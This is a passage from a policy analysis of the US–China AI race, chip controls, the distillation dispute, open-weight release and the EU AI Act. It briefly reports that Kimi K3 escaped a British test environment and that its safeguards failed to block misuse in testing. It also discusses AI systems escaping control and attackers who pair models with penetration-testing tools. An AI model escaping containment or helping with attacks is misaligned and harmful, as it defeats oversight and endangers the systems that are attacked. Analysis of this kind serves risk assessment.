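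A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, and 64 on 4 November, when the company published the model's weights. At launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index (Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026)). Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026)). The choice of date can therefore make the gap look small or large.

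Averages are more informative. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was no better than the best open-weight model then available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch's.

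According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found a larger gap and said it was widening. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder suspects a political agenda, and Artificial Analysis' figures show a fairly steady gap. CAISI's use of some private tests may also help explain the larger gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag further on private tests than on public ones. Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its ability.

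| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, according to NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
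| CAISI, according to The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

None of these measurements supports a lead of one to two years in released models. Only a looser estimate reaches that range, from Nathan Lambert, who wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. Most of these comparisons are between open and closed models. They are a reasonable stand-in for comparing China and the United States only because the leading Chinese models have mostly been open, and they would miss a better Chinese model that its developer kept closed.

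The same number of months can also stand for different amounts of capability. If the length of task that leading models can handle doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months means that the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

Mozilla estimates that closed models double every 5.5 months, so a model 4.4 months behind trails by a factor of 1.74. If the doubling time fell to three months, that factor would rise to about 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point when he put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, and probably six, but added that "the months are denser now" (thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*).

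Mozilla also finds that open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027. This forecast is fragile because it depends on a small number of releases. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

### Computing power and unreleased models

The compute gap may matter more than the benchmark gap, especially if AI starts to do most of the research. A benchmark score shows how well a single model performs, but computing power determines how many copies of it a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended setup for serving it has 64 or more AI chips. A country short of chips could therefore match an American model on a test and still have far fewer agents searching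 for software flaws or doing AI research.

According to 4o4-ai, Lambert was surprised that greater computing power has so far not produced a growing lead on benchmarks. He thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 was further behind in pretraining, which needs enormous amounts of compute, than in later refinement. Both views suggest that benchmarks understate the American lead.

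Unreleased models are the largest unknown. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. The real gap is roughly

public gap + time American companies hold a model back − time Chinese companies hold one back

Outsiders don't know how long companies wait before releasing a model. If, hypothetically, American companies typically waited four months and Chinese companies one, a public American lead of three months would mean a real lead of six. Embedded evaluators could supply dated test results for internal models at American companies, but measuring the real lead would also require such results from Chinese companies.

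### Chip controls and the rule of November 2026

The American advantage in computing power depends partly on export controls. The controls had a large gap, because Chinese companies could train models on advanced American chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice, just as Trump began a trip to China to meet Xi. bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the rule to reports that the department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips.

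Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. At the common length of 16 bits:

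12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second

Running nonstop at full speed, such a cluster would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than four years to reach California's 10²⁶. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could not realistically train a frontier model from scratch on such a cluster, but it could still do a lot of fine-tuning.

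The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where some approved buyers are exempt. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this as part of showing that the exporter did not know of a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain authorisation.

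How much this slows China depends on enforcement. The department will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so it can approve as many as it likes. In December 2025, the administration agreed to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Rediff (2026) reports.

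Restrictions also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. In July, Huawei showed a new AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke. Moonshot is a Huawei partner but has not disclosed what hardware it used for Kimi K3, according to WTOP News' *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026). The 90 days end in mid-February 2027. If the controls work, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year, first in pretraining and in the number of users their developers can serve.

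### The distillation dispute

The NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest official American account of distillation on 8 September 2026, in the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

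American developers bar users in China, so the companies allegedly go through cloud providers, resellers that disguise the customer, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When a developer blocks one route, their software switches to another. The data they collect includes the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training another model than answers alone. The agencies advise American companies to share intelligence about the copying and, when they suspect it, to alter their models' answers subtly so that the copied data is less useful.

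China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation the next day. Its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), also accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too, and of using security agencies to protect private businesses. The ministry called the geographical limits in American user agreements unfair. It offered talks but threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

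The two sides agree that distillation is a normal technique but disagree about whether Chinese companies obtained access improperly. The agencies have the better case because they describe particular routes and models, whereas the ministry issued a general denial and did not discuss the proxies. The ministry's charge of double standards is also weaker than it looks. The American maker of the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged building a product on Moonshot's K2.5, but Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use.

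The agencies are less convincing when they call distillation the "core" of Chinese development. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy. The agencies also say Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Fable was available for about three days in June and again from 1 July, and that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Less than three weeks of access could have improved the final stages of training, but could not have produced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. thezvi likewise considers distillation part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story".

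This dispute affects the race argument more than either government acknowledges. If Chinese companies depend mainly on copying American models, a slower American frontier would give them less to copy, so they would slow down too. If they can advance as fast on their own, a slowdown would let them overtake, but stopping the copying would do little to protect the American lead. The US administration therefore can't fully rely on both the claim that a slowdown would let China overtake and the claim that blocking copying would protect the lead. Chinese progress after American companies have blocked most of the copying would be a good test.

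### How much time rules cost

Compliance affects a race more through the time it takes than the money it costs. There are few good figures for the cost of the frontier duties. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is worth $200 million a year, which would be a tenth of Acme's revenue, but it pays for embedded evaluation that no law requires. Writing a safety framework and several reports should cost a small fraction of that, and mostly occupies different staff from those who train models.

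The possible delays are easier to compare with the lead. This table sets them against Raschka's 93 days:

| Measure | Delay | Share of a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and reports under EU or state law | No required waiting period | None, apart from staff time |
| American suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 | 18 days | 19% |
| Voluntary early access for the US government | Up to 30 days | Up to 32% |
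| Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run | At least 42 days | At least 45% |
| A full stop of one year | 365 days | 392% |

The shares are a rough guide, since a developer can keep working on its next model while a release is delayed. Anthropic's postponement comes closer to a real loss of time because it affects training itself. But the table makes it hard to argue that disclosure rules would hand over the lead, since the administration's own suspension of Fable caused a longer delay than any report that California or Brussels requires.

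American models have so far kept improving under the new rules. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, yet by Raschka's figures the best public American score rose from at least 323 to 368 between June and December 2026. This doesn't prove that the rules haven't slowed development, because all the leading American developers face them and nobody can observe the same companies without them. A better test would measure how long models that were ready waited before going on sale, and how many hours research staff spent on compliance.

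Chinese companies have narrowed the gap while having to file their services before launch. But filing is now closer to registration than to approval, and it does not restrict training. The Chinese experience is therefore good evidence that an industry can grow quickly under filing requirements and content tests, but it is weak evidence about the effects of limiting development. Followers also have an easier task than leaders because they can see which methods worked.

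A real slowdown is different. Suppose that American companies work at a fraction *s* of their normal pace while Chinese companies continue at full speed. A lead of *L* days then lasts

*L* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the United States slowed to half pace while China kept going, a 93-day lead would disappear in 186 days. If it stopped completely, the lead would disappear in 93. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety work. Based on public measurements, the United States could not take that much time alone and stay ahead unless it had a much larger hidden lead, China slowed down too, or Chinese companies really do depend on copying.

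### Racing and cheating

Supporters of pacing reply that a race endangers both sides, whoever is ahead, because an AI system that escapes control would harm more than just the country that lost. In a hypothetical example, a country that races might have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone, while a careful one might have a 4% chance.

- If both race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19%.
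- If only one is careful, it is 1 − 0.96 × 0.90 = 13.6%.
- If both are careful, it is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.8%.

Both countries are safest if both are careful. But a country that is careful alone reduces the risk by only 5.4 percentage points and may lose the lead. If acting alone made losing the lead 30 points more likely, it would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe were more than about five and a half times as bad as losing the lead. People who fear human extinction will think a catastrophe is far worse than that. Much of the disagreement about the race is over the 10% risk, which Trump would presumably put near zero, leaving almost nothing to gain from caution.

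The usual argument is that an agreement nobody can verify favours the side that cheats. A country that slowed down in good faith while its rival secretly raced would face a 13.6% risk while believing it was 7.8%, and would also fall behind. Inspectors can find large data centres by their buildings and power use, but better algorithms and later refinements that need little compute are much harder to detect. If a country with a 93-day lead stopped completely, an inspection system that took six months to discover cheating would be too slow to protect that lead.

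A longer American lead would allow more time to detect cheating, but the chip controls that protect that lead also make China less willing to agree to a slowdown. Chinese officials also worry about cheating, because they cannot see what American companies have not released.

China rejected a plan that would have kept it behind, but nobody has publicly offered it equal limits with inspections on both sides. In September the United States and China agreed only on the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The claim that the rival would never slow down will remain untested until one of them makes a concrete offer that would also bind its own companies.

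## Should the most capable models be released openly?

If two governments agreed to slow AI development, they could inspect the companies they know about, but not everyone who had already downloaded a capable model and was improving it. Open release is therefore a separate dispute from the speed of development, and people who disagree about one may agree about the other. Huang opposed a slowdown in September 2026, while Altman and Hassabis supported one, but all three of their companies had signed a letter that summer defending open-weight models, which Anthropic had not signed.

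### What changes once the weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot stop a criminal from using them or removing the safeguards. Transpacifica's newsletter analysis *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that taking the files down afterwards would achieve almost nothing because copies would remain online. Any limit therefore has to take effect before publication.

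More than 200 companies and organisations argued for open weights in Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier. A start-up can adapt one without paying frontier prices, and neither depends on a single provider that could raise prices or withdraw the product. The signatories also argue that outside researchers can find faults that a closed company might miss or hide. They admit that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

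Supporters of open release cite open-source software, which now runs much of the internet, as their main precedent. The comparison is only partly sound. Programmers can find flaws by reading source code, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading trillions of weights, so outsiders still have to test the model. People install security updates to protect themselves, whereas a criminal has no reason to install one that makes his model refuse his requests.

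The signatories are more convincing about defence. A small company or town council is unlikely to get into a selective programme such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but it can at least use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

### China's open-source policy and its new export list

Chinese leaders present open source as a way to share AI with the world. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that all countries and companies should have equal rights to use AI, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported. He offered Chinese products and experience, particularly to developing countries, and warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies.

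Xi told the same conference a year later that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China would keep publishing its models whatever the risks. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) disputes this because Xi's next point was about security and control. It argues that Beijing insists on both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

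Shortly before the speech, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the meetings said that the talks covered open models as well as closed ones, and that any limits might apply only to future models.

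The result was the draft export list of 16 October. It would ban the export of six AI technologies and restrict 17 more. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that the core technology of a large model, including its weights, would count as restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, which is also roughly where the American state laws begin.
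- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities are among the world's best, by criteria in the draft.

In July, the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) celebrated Kimi K3 for its size of 2.8 trillion parameters. Three months later, national ministries proposed controlling exports of new models that large.

The draft controls are much lighter for open release than they first appear. In its published answers to questions about the draft, the commerce ministry said that companies open-sourcing a restricted technology would automatically get a licence almost as soon as they reported it. The list would not cover technology that is already public or access over the internet, so a foreign customer could use a restricted model on a Chinese company's servers without an export licence.

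The banned technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code for attacks on sensitive systems, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". The draft does not make clear when the ban would cover a general model that can also write good attack code.

Since 16 October, one part of the policy has required companies to register before they transfer any listed technology abroad, including when they license weights to foreigners. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and the procedures for open-sourcing, according to a state-media account relayed in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The automatic licences were still a proposal in mid-November, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat them as an exemption.

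China has thus only partly changed course. Its companies can still publish their best models, but the government now has a procedure that it could tighten later. Thorbecke similarly reads the proposal, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models.

### The American debate of 2026

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House supported open models for practical and strategic reasons. Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, agencies and businesses can apply them to data they cannot send elsewhere, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The White House also argued that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so the United States should have leading ones "founded on American values". The plan let developers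 decide whether to release their models openly. It also told officials to check whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

This policy came under strain in July 2026, when the open model everyone was discussing, Kimi K3, was Chinese. Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models. According to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, they backed off after an outcry from the technology industry and turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open models over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou,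 2026) finds narrower measures instead, such as limits on government purchases and technical defences against copying.

On 4 August, US officials told companies that voluntary pre-release reviews would exclude open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua reported that officials might still review an open model later if its abilities increased sharply. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the same week that American open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play.

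The exemption is misguided because open-weight models need review before release more than closed ones do. If reviewers find a fault in a closed model, its developer can fix it before or after the launch, but the developer of an open-weight model can fix it only before publishing the weights. The best defence of the exemption is that a voluntary American programme could not have compelled Moonshot to take part. American and British government testers also examined Kimi K3 before the weights came out, despite the exemption. But the exemption also covers American developers of open models, whom Washington could have asked to take part.

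Later in August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the list leaves out open-weight models. This omission fits poorly with the claim that open models have geostrategic value, though a list is weak evidence of what officials will do.

### The European exemption

The AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open models, unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. Under Article 53, the developer of an ordinary open model need not write technical documentation for the AI Office or prepare information for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information, under a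 licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or excludes companies with very many users.

A university that publishes a small translation model therefore has little paperwork. But a developer that publishes a model with systemic risk loses the exemption and has all the same frontier duties as the developer of a closed model. The EU's simplification package of summer 2026 did not change the duties on systemic risk, as Constantin noted, although some European companies dislike thresholds that could apply to them as they catch up.

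The Act is more consistent here than the American reviews, because it imposes the strictest requirements on open developers where a mistake would matter most. But several of these requirements assume that the developer still controls the model. A company can test its model and assess the risks before publishing, but afterwards it cannot reliably track incidents on machines it does not know about, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone may download them. The Code of Practice extends this logic by exempting signatories from its security commitment for any model less capable than one already public. Each strong open release therefore lowers the protection that the Code requires for somewhat weaker closed models.

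The rules also leave a gap for users who modify a model. The guidelines generally treat them as its new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1%, so someone who removes a model's safeguards will almost never have duties under these rules, though criminal law still applies to what they do with the model.

### Stated and inferred motives

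All three governments say open models are good for innovation. Their other motives differ, and some appear only in analysts' accounts, not in official texts.

| Government | Motives it states | Motives that others infer |
|---|---|---|
| China | Sharing AI, helping developing countries, keeping dangerous technology under control | Winning foreign users while its models are behind, then having leverage over them |
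| United States | Innovation, American values, global standards | Protecting the market position of particular companies |
| European Union | Research, innovation and economic growth | Less dependence on foreign suppliers |

The inference about China rests on the incentives of companies that trail the leader. A company whose model is slightly worse than the best cannot charge much for it, so it loses little by publishing it. Publishing also attracts developers who build on the model and lowers the prices that rivals can charge. Thorbecke accordingly describes China as having got the world hooked on cheap, open models, though no Chinese official has described it that way.

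If the explanation is right, Chinese companies should publish fewer model weights as they catch up. The evidence so far is mixed. Alibaba launched its latest flagship in November without releasing the weights, but it had already withheld the weights of a top model in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Moonshot published the weights of its best model within two weeks of launch.

Analysts also infer a second motive for the October list. In Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, says that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking ability as a strategic asset. *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, says that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia sees the list as a possible response to Western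 demands for technological sovereignty. The ministry says that the list is meant to prevent misuse and targets no country.

The White House has stated in writing that the United States wants influence, but the motives of the companies that advise it are disputed. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the July debate a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. It also relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied privately against Chinese open models, which undercut their prices, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

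The recitals of the EU's AI Act link open models to research, innovation and growth. Von der Leyen has separately said that Europe needs more AI capability of its own. Open models would serve that aim, though this is an inference. The American order that suspended Fable for 18 days strengthens the inference, because no such order could have switched off a model already running on European servers. But many of the best open models are Chinese. A European company that builds on one can keep using the current version but still depends on Beijing's export policy for the next.

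### Attacks with open models

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging without creating wholly new kinds of attack. It also said that capable open-source models would probably make attacks easier to carry out. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which fits the forecast well.

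The attackers connect an AI model to software designed for testing a network's defences. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* says the model is either a cheap and efficient open one or a closed one reached through illegal resellers. The software searches for systems exposed to the internet and tries lists of weak passwords. Some attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline. None used a new vulnerability, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. But the attacks were faster, because AI can find in minutes a weakness that had gone unnoticed for years.

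According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A writer in Lawfare had argued mid-year that open models were already extremely useful for several parts of a cyberattack, though worse than frontier models at finding and exploiting flaws.

This evidence shows that criminals use open models, but not how much damage they would have done without them, which is what a regulator needs to know. The attackers in the NCSC's report also used closed models through resold access, and press accounts of the report include no breakdown between the two. Resold access is a less dependable substitute because a reseller's account can be closed, but it evidently works.

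Simple attacks that exploit weak passwords are also poor evidence about the most capable models. Attackers who want a cheap method have little need for a model that takes dozens of AI chips to run, and a limit on frontier releases would leave them with the smaller models they already have. Better passwords would do more to stop them, and the NCSC also stresses basic security.

The case for a limit depends more on future models. In June the UK's AI Security Institute warned that open models could soon approach the hacking ability of Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Kimi K3 had not reached that level, but its safeguards did not block misuse in a joint test by the institute and CAISI, NIST reported. CrowdStrike documents the misuse of open models but signed the July letter, so it evidently still thinks they are worth having.

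### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. At the launch in October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises while keeping general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company tested how well the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. It scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

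The filtered model thus failed about twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. Filtering training data suits open-weight models because users can train away a model's refusals, but they have to supply any knowledge it never learned.

The reduction looks smaller beside the progress between versions. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%. The share of the improvement that filtering removed was therefore

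(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

The model released to the public was still far better at hacking than the previous one, although about a sixth of the gain had been removed. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from general programming skill, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding it. If so, developers can't filter out hacking ability without also making their models worse at the work customers pay for.

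Moonshot has not shown how long the reduction would last. A determined group could collect public material on hacking and fine-tune the model with it. The relevant experiment would measure the resources this takes. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative because it allows Moonshot to publish any model that is worse at hacking than the best existing model. The permitted level of danger therefore rises whenever Anthropic or OpenAI improves a closed model. A fixed limit, such as one on the ability to break into a defended company network unaided, would stay the same as closed models improved.

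It is also unclear how voluntary the step was. The draft export list appeared only a week before Moonshot launched the model, too late to have shaped the training data. But ministries had been consulting companies about the list since the first half of the year. Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, which suggests that Chinese developers were responding to the same signals.

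### Acting before publication

Governments have options between banning open weights and ignoring them, such as requiring a delay before release. Moonshot first offered both Kimi models on its own servers and scheduled the release of the weights for about 11 days later. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities. During such a delay, outsiders can test the actual product and the developer can still change its mind about releasing the weights.

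Eleven days is short when the American review of closed models allows up to 30. Kimi K3 also escaped from a British test environment, and a result like that deserves a closer look before anyone publishes the weights. A required interval before release, with a test for hacking and biological abilities, would delay open developers by a few weeks and leave most of their models untouched. It would work best if the main governments used similar tests, since a model published in one country is available in all of them.

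## Can European rules bind American and Chinese developers?

No European company is close to the leading frontier developers, so the AI Act's frontier duties fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. The Brussels research institute CEPS (2026) notes that the Act's systemic-risk provisions already apply to foreign developers that place a model on the European market. But a company might ignore the Act or comply only in Europe.

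### The Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) described how European rules spread abroad without other countries' agreement. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow the European rule. If making a second, laxer version for other markets would cost more than it saved, the company sells the European version everywhere. For example, a toy maker that has to remove a chemical from toys sold in Europe may find it cheaper to remove it from every toy than to run two production lines.

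Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must have the expertise and power to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also target something that cannot move out of their reach, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, making separate versions of a product for different markets must be impractical or too expensive.

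A company can follow the European rule worldwide or only in Europe, which adds the cost of a separate version. It stays in Europe if the profit it expects there is greater than the extra cost of the cheaper option. If it stays, it applies the rule worldwide when that is the cheaper option.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether EU rules on AI would change products sold elsewhere. They wrote a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when the AI Act was still a draft with no duties specific to frontier models.

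### How well the conditions fit frontier models

The EU has about 450 million consumers, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. Suppose that Acme, the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, earned a quarter of it there, or $500 million a year. Acme's largest possible fine, $60 million, would equal 44 days of European sales, and it would probably rather pay that than leave. An order to withdraw its model would cost it more than eight times as much every year, so the threat of losing the market matters more than the fine.

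European rules tend to spread abroad when companies can't easily make a separate version for Europe, which is only partly true of frontier models. A developer trains a model once and is unlikely to train another for Europe. A rule that changes the training data therefore changes the model for everyone, and a safety test done for the EU is equally valid in the United States. Developers can vary access by region much more easily. American developers already bar users in China, and any of them could launch later in Europe or leave out a feature there. We should therefore expect European rules on training and testing to spread, but rules on release and features to spread much less.

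The Commission's control over the European market gives it leverage over models that companies sell there, because consumers can't easily leave. Laboratories can be anywhere, so the Commission has less leverage over a research model in California that only its developer will use.

The EU's rules are stricter than American federal policy, but California and New York require many of the same documents. A safety framework that satisfies all three is therefore weak evidence that the EU rules changed a developer's behavior. How developers handle harmful manipulation would be better evidence, because the EU rules impose duties on it and the state laws do not.

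The EU's ability to check compliance is probably the weakest of the five. It got access to Anthropic's most powerful model about three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Access alone is also not enough. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices so that the AI Office can compare companies. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. They would resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators, except that they would be officials.

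### Who has signed the Code of Practice

Kroet (2025) reported just before the duties took effect that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. The big companies Kroet mentioned, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were all still listed, so the companies that left were probably small. Anthropic and OpenAI were also listed.

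The best evidence that European rules influence American developers is that the companies with the leading models accepted a detailed European rulebook they could have refused, while their own government was attacking European digital law. Two days before the Commission gained its power to fine developers, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work follows the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

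Publishing safety documents worldwide is weaker evidence that European rules have a worldwide effect. Once a company has written a safety document for Brussels, publishing it for everyone costs almost nothing, so *G* is close to zero. Several companies had also published such documents before European law required anything of them. Stronger evidence would be a developer retraining a model, or postponing a launch everywhere, because of a risk assessment it made under the Code.

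Some developers have not met even the relatively easy duty of publishing a training-data summary, though they have longer to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted the summaries as enforcement began. If the title's two figures cover every summary the group expected, about a third were missing. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The group concedes that OpenAI may not need a separate summary if Sol is built on Luna.

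### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Among the largest American developers, only Meta has rejected the Code entirely. This mattered less while its models were clearly behind. But in October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude in coding and professional work. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Meta published no benchmarks to support this. It was the company's third claim of this kind in 2026.

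Under the Act, developers who publish a model's weights are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk. Constantin thinks Meta's duties in Europe depend on whether it publishes the weights of Muse Wonder. But if the model is as capable as Meta says, it very likely poses systemic risk, and publishing the weights would not exempt Meta.

Meta does not object to European codes in general, since in July 2026 it agreed to sign a separate one on labelling AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision as part of work the company had been doing since 2024. Help Net Security reports that more than 180 organisations have signed that code. Meta seems willing to sign a code when it resembles what the company already does. Because Meta refused to sign the other code, it is a good test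 of whether the Commission can enforce the law on a company that has not agreed to the Commission's preferred way of complying.

xAI's partial signature is less of a defiance than it looks. On safety, which is where the frontier duties lie, it has promised the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. On transparency and copyright, it has to show by other means that it meets the law.

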